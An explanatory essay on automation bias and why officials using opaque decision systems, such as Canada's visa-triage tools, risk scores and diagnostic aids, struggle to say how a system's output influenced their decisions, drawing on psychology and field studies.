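# Why officers who use opaque decision systems may be unable to explain how the system influenced them

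## The officer, the opaque system and the explanation that is asked for

Visa officers, police officers, benefits caseworkers, judges and clinicians often see a computer system's assessment when making decisions about other people. The assessment may be a risk score, a warning flag, a place in a ranking, a recommendation or a summary of the file, and they often cannot see how the system produced it. An applicant, a supervisor or a court may later ask them to explain the decision, and some laws and policies also require an explanation of the part the system played. Even honest, trained and forewarned people may be unable to explain that part, for reasons that have as much to do with human judgment as with computers.

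Canada's immigration department is a useful first example because it has published assessments of many of its tools, and lawyers, applicants and researchers have publicly argued with it about what the tools do.

### How Canada sorts applications before an officer decides

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using statistical models in 2018 to sort visitor-visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it added a model for every other country, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system let the department assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster.

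IRCC then introduced tools in September 2023 to process work permit applications from people already in Canada. *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* (IRCC, 2023) describes two functions. One sorts files by complexity and sends them to officers with the right expertise. The other identifies routine files and can find the applicant eligible. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. Only an officer can refuse an application. Files that the tool does not approve go to an officer for a full review, and many of them may still succeed.

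Officers receive an Excel spreadsheet that shows the triage result for each application beside key facts from the file, so they don't have to search for those facts in the case management system. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the questionnaire that officials completed for the work-permit tools, describes this spreadsheet (Canada's Open Government Portal gives the release date as 25 September 2023). The officials write that the spreadsheet presents the triage result neutrally, that officers still review everything relevant in the application, and that officers are "trained to not let the triage results influence their decisions". They add that the user manual tells officers that the triage bins are administrative groupings and don't indicate a client's risk. IRCC lists the training and the manual's guidance as safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to favour an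 automated output over other available evidence.

The sentence about training reports an instruction, and IRCC gives no figure in the assessment for how well officers follow it. Following it would also take an unusual skill. Officers can tell when they have finished checking a passport number, but to keep a triage result from influencing a decision, they have to notice the influence as it happens, or at least recognise it afterwards, and then remove it.

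The closest thing to a test in IRCC's assessment is a quality check. Staff monitor whether officers reach the same positive eligibility findings as the tools, and the department says this ensures the tools have introduced no bias. The check could well expose a tool that approves people whom officers would not. It is weaker evidence about the officers, because they may agree with the tool either because it is right or because they saw its answer first. IRCC does not say in the assessment whether the officers who do the checking know what the tool decided.

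For visitor visas, the department chose a different safeguard. *Is This Not Enough?*, by Das, Ahmed and colleagues at the University of Toronto (2026), analyses the impact assessment for that system, together with an outside review and several thousand Reddit posts by applicants. According to the assessment, officers are not told the rules the system uses to sort applications and receive no information about its analysis. This is meant to prevent them from relying on either.

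The insulation is incomplete, though. An officer who opens a file and finds its eligibility still undecided can infer that the tool did not approve it, and so learns something about the applicant without seeing the system's analysis. The department evidently expects officers to make this inference, since officials explained in IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2024) that officers are taught that the lack of an automated approval is not a recommendation to refuse.

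### What is hidden, and from whom

An *officer* is a person who has authority to make a decision about someone else and sees a system's output before deciding, such as a sentencing judge with a risk score or a doctor with a diagnostic alert. The *output* is whatever the system shows the officer, such as a score, tier, recommendation or summary. A *black-box system* is one whose user cannot inspect or follow how it gets from input to output, because the process is secret, too complex, or both.

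IRCC uses that last term more narrowly. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* applies it to artificial intelligence whose logic even data experts do not understand well. The department says that it uses some technology of this kind to sort messages from clients, but none to make decisions on applications. The rules that sort applications have an if-then form, which reviewers can read. The department gives the example of a rule that sends an application to an officer if it needs additional documents.

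As far as the published evidence goes, that description of the technology is fair, but it concerns what the best-placed expert can follow. Someone who has to explain a decision needs to know what they can follow themselves. The analyst who maintains the visitor-visa model can understand it fully even if it is a black box to the officer who handles the file.

The origin of the rules is a separate matter, though commentary on the Canadian tools easily confuses the two. Staff wrote the rules for the work-permit tools without machine learning. For overseas visitor visas, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists both rules that officers developed and rules from "advanced analytics", the department's name for machine learning that searches past applications for patterns. Such a pattern might indicate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. People review these rules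 before the department uses them, and the system does not adopt new ones by itself. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) gives the department's reply to a member of Parliament who asked about its impact assessments. A table in the reply also shows whether each system used artificial intelligence, with "No" for the work-permit tools and "Yes" for visitor-visa triage.

The machine-learned system is simple in form. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the visitor-visa model in 2018, a year before the government's directive on automated decisions took effect, according to the record for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022). The reviewers found a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the facts of a file that ends in a category. They praised its transparency and suggested trying more complex methods, including neural networks. Das and colleagues report that the department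 kept the trees because they were easier to explain. The officer cannot follow this model because nobody shows it to them.

Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, had already complained about this to a parliamentary committee. In *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, Bellissimo (2022) wrote that the visitor-visa system sorted files into low, medium and high complexity, and that neither the public nor the deciding officers had access to the rules or the data behind them. He worried that triage might create barriers that officers then repeat in their own assessments. Without the rules, he argued, outsiders could not find out whether that happens.

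The work-permit tools are an even clearer example of secrecy without complexity. In the tools' assessment, IRCC states that it may withhold the rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system, and that it cannot disclose the spreadsheets. Yet on the same form, officials answered "No" when asked whether the algorithm would be "a (trade) secret", and "No" again when asked whether it would be hard to interpret or explain. Both answers are defensible if the first question is about commercial secrets and the second is about what the department itself can understand, but an applicant would answer both differently. IRCC does not say in the assessment whether the officers who receive the spreadsheet can read the rules.

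The department has good reason to keep such rules private to prevent fraud, since applicants who know a threshold could present applications that just clear it. Das and colleagues suggest that secrecy may also give officers more to verify, because applicants who cannot learn the criteria guess at them and may shape or misrepresent their applications to fit their guesses. The study did not measure this effect.

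A third obstacle is lack of expertise. Even with the complete decision tree, including every threshold, an officer might be unable to work out what it implies for an unusual file. Distinguishing these obstacles matters because they need different remedies. A simpler model reduces complexity but not secrecy. Disclosure ends secrecy, but officers may lack the training to use what is disclosed. Teaching them statistics will not help with rules they are not allowed to see.

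All of these obstacles concern how the applicant's data leads to the output, but how the output affects the decision can also be opaque. The philosophical paper *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* proposes a two-part definition, and meeting either part makes an algorithm opaque to some degree. Under part (a), an algorithm is opaque if the decision-maker or the person affected cannot easily find out how much any single feature of the world contributed to its result. Under part (b), it is opaque if people cannot easily understand how the result figures in the decision.

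The paper's opening example has both parts. Eric Loomis was convicted in Wisconsin in 2013 of eluding the police. The judge consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that had rated Loomis a high risk of reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed on the ground that the program's method was a trade secret, which is a complaint about part (a), and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. If the company had published all of its code, anyone could have traced the rating back to facts about Loomis, but nobody could have learned from the code whether a lower rating would have meant a shorter sentence.

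On part (b), *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* notes that one source of ignorance is that decision-makers may not disclose the role the result played. An order to disclose can fix this only if the decision-maker knows what that role was. Someone who does not know how far they relied on a score can obey the order in full and still leave the reader uninformed.

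### The dispute over what triage does

The Canadian argument in 2026 was about part (b). In its February briefing, IRCC defended its practice by saying that none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal, and that officers make every refusal after a thorough review. The briefing also describes a fraud-detection tool that looks for risk patterns and identifies applications for further verification. Its results do not go directly to the officers who decide, partly to guard against an officer refusing an application "simply because it was flagged".

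Lawyers who act for refused applicants remained concerned. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* (2026), Yameena Ansari pointed out that applicants cannot formally challenge a triage classification, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed said she had seen the language of risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. She cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application, and argued that officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once it is flagged as high-risk.

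In reply, the department told New Canadian Media that its tools are "primarily rules-based", work under human oversight, and do not make or alter decisions. The last claim is accurate for refusals, but IRCC's own public account describes some tools as making decisions to approve all or part of an application. The reply also addresses only what the tools are built to do, while the lawyers are asking how the outputs affect the officers who read them. Placing an application in a tier labelled "complex" does not recommend a decision. It may have no effect on the officer, or it may change how long they spend on a bank statement or how suspiciously they read it.

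Neither side has produced the evidence that would settle this. Ziaie Moayyed, an experienced practitioner, infers from files that officers hunt for reasons, but she cannot see how they would have decided the same files without a flag. The notes contain almost no risk language, which could mean that officers don't record the system's influence, consistent with her account, or that there was little to record, consistent with the department's. The Toronto study doesn't settle the question either. Das and colleagues collected posts from five Reddit communities, and only about 5% of the posts fell into the clusters specific to visitor visas. Applicants there compared bank balances, travel histories and waiting times to work out why officers had refused them. That is good evidence of how little applicants can see, but they did not observe how officers made the decisions.

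### Three meanings of "explain"

One of the posts contains a refusal letter to a traveller who had applied for a visa to pass through Canada, with a layover of about four hours. The officer was not satisfied that he would leave at the end of his stay, as paragraph 179(b) of the immigration regulations requires, and said that his assets and financial situation were insufficient for the trip. The friend who posted the letter said the traveller had reported C$1,500 for the stay and asked, "Is this not enough?" Das and colleagues took their title from that question.

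The letter explains the decision in one sense. It gives a *justification*, meaning the facts and rules that support the decision, whether or not they caused it. An officer can readily supply this, because the officer has the file and the regulation is public. A colleague or a judge can then check whether the facts in the file meet the terms of the regulation. The justification may be poor, as the friend suspected here, but others can judge it without knowing what the officer was thinking.

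Someone might instead want to know why the system sorted the file as it did. The answer is a *model explanation*, an account of why a system gave a particular output, such as a list of the factors that raised a score. With a decision tree, an analyst can follow the file down the branches and see which tests it passed and failed. For the work-permit tools, officials confirmed in IRCC's assessment that the system can produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required. The department may show the officer only part of this explanation, or none of it, but somebody can look it up.

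The traveller might also ask whether he would have received his visa if the officer had never known how the system sorted his file. This is a question about *influence*, the difference between the officer's decision and the one the same officer would have made on the same file without the system's output. The officer may have read the bank statement without expecting a problem and judged it inadequate. Or the officer may have known that the tool had not approved the file, expected a weakness, and found one in the bank statement. The officer could sincerely sign the same letter in either case, so the traveller cannot learn the answer from it.

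Official records do not supply the missing explanation. According to IRCC, the work-permit system's audit trail holds every recommendation or decision the system makes and the software version used. The department also logs each time someone overrides the tool. An override shows that an officer decided differently from the tool. When the two agree, the log contains two matching entries and does not show what the officer would have concluded alone.

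Canadian policy already treats these as separate matters. For systems at this impact level, the explanation a refused client receives must separately cover the system's role, its output and the justification for the decision. A department can describe the system's role in general terms, by stating that a tool sorts applications by complexity, even if nobody knows how the sorting affected the client's case.

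Cassandra Fultz, who also represents applicants, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals that do not engage with the evidence. She said it hardly matters whether such wording comes from a person or from automation, since it falls short of the legal standard either way. She is surely right about badly reasoned refusals, but well-reasoned ones are a harder case because many files would support either answer. If the tier tipped the officer towards refusal, the applicant lost a visa because of it, even if the letter gives respectable grounds. The department's own safeguard, an instruction to resist influence, also works only as well as officers can detect that influence.

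The claim to be tested is that officers who use opaque decision systems may be able to justify a decision well and partly explain the system's output, but barely able to say how that output affected their judgment.

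## What it means for an output to influence a decision

The refused traveller wants to know whether the officer would have decided differently without the output. This definition of influence is *counterfactual* because it compares the actual decision with one that never took place. If both decisions would have been the same, the output had no influence.

Researchers who study algorithmic advice use nearly the same definition. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) defines a person's "potential decisions" as what the person would decide under each message a system might send, including no message. The paper's example is a hiring manager. A visa officer who would approve a certain application without a recommendation has four possible patterns of potential decisions.

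| Pattern | If the system recommends refusal | If it recommends nothing | If it recommends approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | approve | approve | approve |
| Comply | refuse | approve | approve |
| Defy | approve | approve | refuse |
| Change | refuse | approve | refuse |

An officer who would refuse unaided has four more possible responses, which mirror these. McLaughlin and Spiess later assume that nobody defies or changes, since such behaviour makes sense only if the system is badly designed or the incentives are perverse. But the middle column is missing for any real file. If the system recommended refusal and the officer refused, she may have complied, or she may have ignored the recommendation and refused for her own reasons.

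### Agreement, reliance and having looked

How often an officer agrees with a tool does not show how much it influenced her, though people often confuse the two because agreement is easy to count. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own prior judgment. Suppose an officer's decisions match a tool's recommendations on 90 files out of 100. If she would have matched it on 80 files anyway, and followed the tool on 10 of the other 20, her reliance level is 50%. If she would have matched it on 90 anyway, and never followed the tool on the other 10, her reliance level is zero. The paper leaves reliance undefined where the person and the AI reach the same answer independently.

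Acting on an output differs from being influenced by it. An officer may refuse an application because of its score without reading the bank statement, which would have led her to refuse it anyway. She relied on the score, but it made no difference to the result. Another officer may give no thought to a "routine" label and still read the file faster because of it.

An officer can look at an output without being influenced by it. She can read a score, find it absurd and decide exactly as she would have without it, and an access log will show only that she opened the screen. Influence also does not imply a mistake, because a useful tool should change some decisions.

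### The weight of advice

Psychologists have a standard measure of how far advice moves people. A participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, a hypothetical officer might put the risk that a visitor will overstay at 20%, see a score of 60% and settle on 35%. She has moved 15 of the 40 percentage points between her first estimate and the score, so the weight she gave the score is 15/40, or 0.375. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it.

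That would be an ordinary result. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average for advice from a company's AI system was 38%. Many of these tasks have little in common with casework (a typical one is to guess the distance between two cities), so the figures are at best a rough guide to what officers do.

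A score can also change an officer's estimate without changing her decision. If the invented officer refuses anyone whose risk she puts above 30%, the score causes her to refuse the visitor a visa. If her limit is 50%, she grants the visa with or without the score.

The formula can't be used when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. Such cases are also uninformative, as *Belief Revision and Delusions* explains, because a person who keeps their own answer looks the same as one who adopts the advice. Only 2.33% of answers in that experiment had to be left out for this reason, but the share could be far larger in an office where a tool and its users usually agree.

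The more common difficulty is that the officer makes no first estimate, because at work the score is usually on the screen when she opens the file. Afterwards, only the score of 60% and her conclusion of 35% are known. The weight is 0.375 if she would have said 20% unaided, 0.5 if she would have said 10%, and zero if she would have said 35%. Researchers often avoid this problem by collecting a decision before showing the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this method. They note that researchers cannot observe anyone switching when the advice is there from the start.

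An employer could require officers to record a first judgment, but the requirement changes how the output affects them. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessments at once, and eight saw them only after entering a provisional diagnosis. Those who saw the assessments at once accepted 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first.

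The system flagged a finding whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings just below that threshold should closely resemble those just above it, so a sudden jump in acceptance there was probably caused by the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 11 for those who committed to their own reading first. With groups this small, the jump is better evidence than the gap between 71% and 65%, which passed only a lenient statistical test. The radiologists who committed first later revised only 70 of 10,560 findings. Measuring influence by those revisions would suggest that the AI hardly mattered, which would be wrong for the radiologists who saw its output from the start.

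Seeing advice before forming a view can also push people away from it. In five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found that people who saw advice first gave fewer estimates close to it than people who judged first. They were also more inclined to criticise the advice and look for further cues. Because the direction of the effect varies between settings, no standard correction can convert results from studies where people judge first and then revise into an estimate of an output's influence in ordinary use.

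### How an output can act

An output can reach a decision by several routes, and some leave the officer much more to notice than others.

A score can act as a starting number that pulls an officer's estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) gives an example. People who are first asked whether Elvis Presley died before or after the age of 45 tend to guess a lower age at death than people who are first asked about 75. Unlike those ages, a risk score may carry real information, so moving towards it can be sensible. An officer who began at a score of 60% and worked down to 35% will probably remember the 60%, but she cannot remember what figure she would have reached by starting from the file, because she never made that estimate.

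Outputs also direct *attention*. Software that reads chest X-rays may draw a box around a suspicious patch. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study, with three radiologists, of which parts of their visual search such boxes affect. The study used an eye tracker, which can record glances that a reader would struggle to list afterwards. Formal models tend to omit this effect on attention. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) writes a decision as y = g(n, x′), where n is the recommendation and x′ stands for the features of the case that affect the person's decision, and it treats the choice of those features as fixed. But a flag that sends an officer to the bank statement and away from the employer's letter changes x′ as well as n. Afterwards, she can recall what she examined but has little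 to recall about what she passed over.

Third, the output may change how an officer interprets ambiguous evidence. A large deposit a week before an application may be a gift from a parent or a loan that the applicant will repay once the visa arrives. An officer may be more likely to assume it is a loan if the system has labelled the application "high-risk" than if it has labelled it "routine". This kind of influence could be the hardest to notice, because the officer's suspicion seems to come from the deposit itself. If asked for her reasons, she will point to the bank statement, which does show the deposit.

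The output can also change *how much proof the officer demands*, even if her view of the facts stays the same. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who weighs the cost of jailing someone needlessly, c₁, against the cost of releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear, c₂. The judge should release anyone whose risk is no higher than c₁/(c₁ + c₂). With invented costs of 1 and 3, the limit is 25%. If the system recommends jail, and the judge expects an extra cost of 1 for releasing someone against that advice and being wrong, the limit falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 1), or 20%. She would then jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 22%, whom she would have released without the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the extra cost may come from fear of an audit or a public backlash, which a judge could well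 be aware of. It may also come from a general dislike of losses measured against a default, which could feel to her like ordinary caution.

A label can affect how long an officer spends on a file. Until 2020 Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green for risk. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined its use. According to EIN, an immigration-law information service, the inspectors were confident that officers did not refuse red files automatically. They were less comfortable with the combination of daily output expectations and grant rates near 100%, and they asked the department to address the risk of "confirmation bias" in green files that ended in a visa. The Home Office rejected that part of the recommendation because it did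 not agree that streaming "determines" an officer's final decision. But a label can influence a decision without determining it, so the reply does not resolve the inspectors' concern. An officer may know that she handled a green file quickly but attribute her speed to the file being simple rather than to the label.

Of the ways an output can influence a decision, people seem readiest to report a change in their *confidence*. In a survey after the X-ray experiment, the radiologists who had seen the AI from the start were more inclined than the others to say it had increased their confidence. Confidence helps determine when an officer stops looking, asks a colleague or writes to the applicant for another document. An officer can easily notice feeling confident, but she may be unable to tell how much of that feeling came from the evidence and how much from a score that happened to match her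 view.

### Hard cases

Under this definition, an output has no influence on the result if the officer would have reached the same decision without it, even if she agrees with the output and quotes it in her notes. It may still help her decide faster or more confidently, so anyone who claims that an output influenced a decision needs to specify whether they mean the result or the way she reached it.

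An officer who overrides a tool may still move her decision toward its recommendation. Suppose the tool recommends refusal, and she grants a stay of one month where she would otherwise have granted six. The log records an override, and she may remember rejecting the tool's advice, but the recommendation shortened the visitor's stay by five months. The definition covers this case only if "decision" includes the length and conditions of the stay, not just the yes or no. McLaughlin and Spiess similarly acknowledge that one assumption of their 2024 model fails when a person's action has dimensions that a yes-or-no record omits, such as effort or timing.

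Under this definition, a score can have no influence on a decision even if the officer relied on it alone. Suppose a file contains a very high risk score and an employer's letter that appears to be forged, and the officer would have refused the application because of either one. Without the score, she would have found the letter and refused, so the score's influence is zero. Yet she may have acted on the score without ever opening the letter. Zero is the right answer if the applicant asks whether he would have been better off without the system, but not if a supervisor asks what the officer relied on. If the applicant later proves that the letter was genuine, the score becomes decisive, although the officer's conduct has not changed.

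An output can also influence a decision by leading an officer to leave a document unopened. For example, a system might mark a visa file as routine when its last attachment records an earlier deportation. The officer reads the form and the bank statement, finds them in order and grants the visa without opening the attachment. Without the mark, she would have opened it and refused. Every reason she gives for her decision is true, and no step in her reasoning refers to the mark. She cannot find its influence by reviewing her thoughts, because its effect was that she never considered the deportation.

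The last case is an officer who has worked with a system for years. She has learned which combinations of age, job and travel history it marks as high risk, and she now treats them with suspicion even when it is switched off. Removing the output from today's file would not change her decision, so the output's influence on that file is zero. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this by distinguishing the decision a person makes when a system is in use but gives no output from the one they would make if there were no system. For the experienced officer, both may differ from what she would have decided if she had never used the system. Because the definition measures only an output's effect on a decision, not the system's effect on the officer over time, zero influence on today's file does not prove that she is independent of the system.

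A missing output can be informative, as with the Canadian files that the tool did not approve. The comparison should therefore be with an officer who has no output and draws no conclusion from its absence.

### Why nobody sees the comparison case

To observe a score's influence on a single file, someone would need to compare the decision the officer made with the score to the one she would have made without it. She makes only the first, and nobody can recover the second afterwards. If she reviews the file again with the score hidden, she still remembers the score and her first decision. A colleague who never saw the score may be stricter or more lenient than she is, and a similar file may differ in the one detail that mattered. McLaughlin and Spiess note the same limit in their model, where, without further assumptions, one can observe only the decision made under the recommendation the case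 received.

Even an officer with perfect memory and complete honesty could not observe what she would have decided without the output, and neither could a researcher who filmed her at work. Doctors face the same problem when they ask whether a drug cured a particular patient. Clinical trials address it by comparing groups. An office could similarly withhold outputs from randomly chosen files, but it would learn only the average effect across many files, not whether the output changed a particular decision.

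An estimate that the officer records before seeing the score comes closest to an exception. It is her own judgment of the same case, made without the output. But she commits herself to it first, knowing that a score is coming, and the X-ray experiment suggests that the same output can have a different effect on someone who sees it from the start. In most offices, nobody records such an estimate.

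Although an officer can't observe the decision she would have made without the score, she can sometimes work it out by imagining the file without it. People make such comparisons all the time and often get them right. If the applicant lacks a document that the law requires, she can say with confidence that she would have refused him regardless of the score. If the score was the only thing against him, she can be nearly as sure that she would have granted the visa without it.

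Between those extremes, an officer who imagines the file without the score is predicting her own behaviour after seeing the score. She would have to read the ambiguous deposit as though she had never suspected it, and guess how long she would have spent on the file if it had carried no label. If she left a document unopened, she would also need to know what was in it. She may still predict correctly, but nothing in the file will confirm it. A score is most likely to have tipped the decision in close cases, where she also has the least basis for her prediction. Her confidence doesn't show that the prediction is right, which is why experiments such as *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) record whether people recognise an AI's influence separately from how far their decisions changed.

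## Automation bias: how outputs move trained decision-makers

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied automation bias by comparing people who have an automated aid with people who do not, or by planting errors in the aid's advice and counting how many people follow them. They began with students and pilots in simulators, and researchers have since tested fingerprint examiners, radiologists and child-protection workers.

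### What counts as automation bias

Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error in *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a *commission error* when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. The visa officer who never opened the attachment about a deportation, because the system had marked the file as routine, made an omission error. She would make a commission error if she refused an application because the system flagged the employer as fictitious, even though the file contained the company's registration.

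*Complacency*, a related idea, means poor monitoring of a system that people assume is working. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) distinguish the two by how the system fails, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice exposing complacency. Skitka counts both errors as automation bias. Whatever the label, an officer who followed a false flag can at least remember the flag, whereas an officer who missed something because the system didn't flag it has nothing to recall.

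Anchoring, the pull of a starting number, and automation bias can occur separately. The question about Elvis Presley's age produced anchoring without a machine, and a pilot can show automation bias by obeying a warning light that gives no number. A risk score of 60% could produce both at once, and a single decision would not reveal how much each contributed.

An officer whose system is right more often than she is would be sensible to give it weight, though she will sometimes make a mistake by following it. She has then over-relied on the system in that file, but the mistake doesn't prove that she has automation bias. To show bias, a researcher has to show that she had better evidence available and gave it too little weight. This is hard in an office, where no document is certain to be right, and easier in a simulator, where the experimenter can make some of the instruments perfectly reliable.

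### Wrong advice beside perfect instruments

Skitka asked 80 undergraduates to perform tasks loosely based on flying an airliner. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons in response to 100 events, which occurred when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave directives for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong directive for six more. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

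Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and 23% of them followed all six. Yet the aid was useful overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

Both groups faced the same events and only the aid differed, so the difference in missed events directly measures the aid's influence. The students' answers to a questionnaire afterwards are just as relevant to what an officer can explain. On average they underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Someone can therefore believe that a tool is fallible, say so sincerely, and still fail to check it. The group that missed more events also reported trying as hard as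 the other.

Still, the students seem to have known something general about how they were using the aid. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. But this general awareness is much less than knowing which of the 100 events they had missed because of the aid.

In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs shared the monitoring, with one student in each pair acting as co-pilot. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which may have distracted them, but a colleague who countersigns decisions in a busy office has other work too.

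Students have little at stake in a simulated flight, and they had only just learned the task. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, therefore tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on electronic screens. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

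Mosier and colleagues report that pilots, when describing their decisions afterwards, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A real engine fire, for example, would normally produce several signs. A pilot who acts on a warning alone may later recall the other signs too, because they belong to the kind of event he believed was happening.

A pilot with a false memory of this kind will explain that he acted because the warning and other signs agreed, when the warning was in fact his only reason. He remembers relying on the other signs too, so he is not hiding how much he relied on the automation.

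Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), describes a related gap between what pilots say and what they do. In a simulator, all the pilots obeyed a false automated alert to shut down an engine. In an interview, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce an engine's power to idle after such an alert, not shut it down. They probably gave a fairly accurate account of the rule they had learned, though they had not followed it in the simulator.

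In casework, unlike in the cockpit, the file survives. If an officer remembers a second suspicious deposit that never existed, a reviewer can discover the error by checking the bank statement. The reviewer has no such check when the officer remembers that an applicant sounded evasive at interview, or that the whole application "felt wrong" before she noticed the flag.

### Looking at evidence without taking it in

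Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of complacency and studies of automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects, and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They argued that describing automation bias only as a shortcut, in which a person accepts the output and skips the search for other evidence, leaves out attention. Making sure that people look at other evidence may therefore not be enough to prevent the bias.

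Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once. Manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and people attend to the tasks that seem to need it. If the system has worked well for weeks, this is a sensible way to divide limited attention until the system fails. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners.

Attention can also fail after a person has looked for evidence. Someone who follows a wrong recommendation may have called up the reading that contradicts it and looked at the number without taking in what it meant, perhaps because they already expected it to match the recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to experiments in which people fail to notice an object in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

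An officer who wrongly accepts a flag may never have opened the document that contradicted it, in which case an access log could show that she didn't. She may have read and understood the document but decided that the system was more likely to be right, and then she can probably say so. Or she may have opened the document and looked through it without noticing the crucial line. The log will then show that she opened it, and she will truthfully say that she checked it, but neither the log nor her account will show that the flag affected how she read.

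This is a serious problem for any safeguard that asks officers to confirm that they considered the whole file. Officers can confirm that they opened the file and intended to consider it, but they are much less able to confirm that they noticed everything they looked at, because they cannot list what they missed.

Systems that are hard to follow make such lapses more likely. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes modern cockpits in which simple displays conceal complicated machinery and the same figure can have different meanings in different modes. One of its examples is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. Investigators believed that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The control unit showed "–33", but the aircraft was in a different mode, in which that setting meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and it flew into a mountainside.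 The pilots had entered the setting themselves, so they were not following bad advice, but the crash shows that a person can read a figure correctly and misunderstand what it means. An officer might likewise report that she considered a risk score of 7, without knowing that she had mistaken a rank for a percentage.

### Fingerprints, mammograms and the weight given to risk

Fingerprint examiners' work is closer to an officer's than a pilot's is, because examiners judge one case after another rather than monitoring a machine for hours. When police search a database for a print found at a crime scene, the computer returns a list of candidates, with the most similar at the top, and an examiner compares each with the original. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) put 3,680 such lists into the normal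 casework of 23 examiners and controlled where on the list the matching print appeared. Each list involved 15 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. They were also more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

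A high position on the computer's list of candidate prints is normally useful information, because the computer puts likelier matches first, so it is reasonable for an examiner to search harder at the top. But the examiner testifies about whether the ridges of two prints correspond, and a court assumes that this judgment comes from the prints alone. An examiner who stopped examining the twelfth candidate too soon would explain the decision by listing differences between the two prints, without mentioning the candidate's position on the list. The examiner may have no reason to think that the position mattered.

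*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects people from automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. After ten practice images with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

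| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

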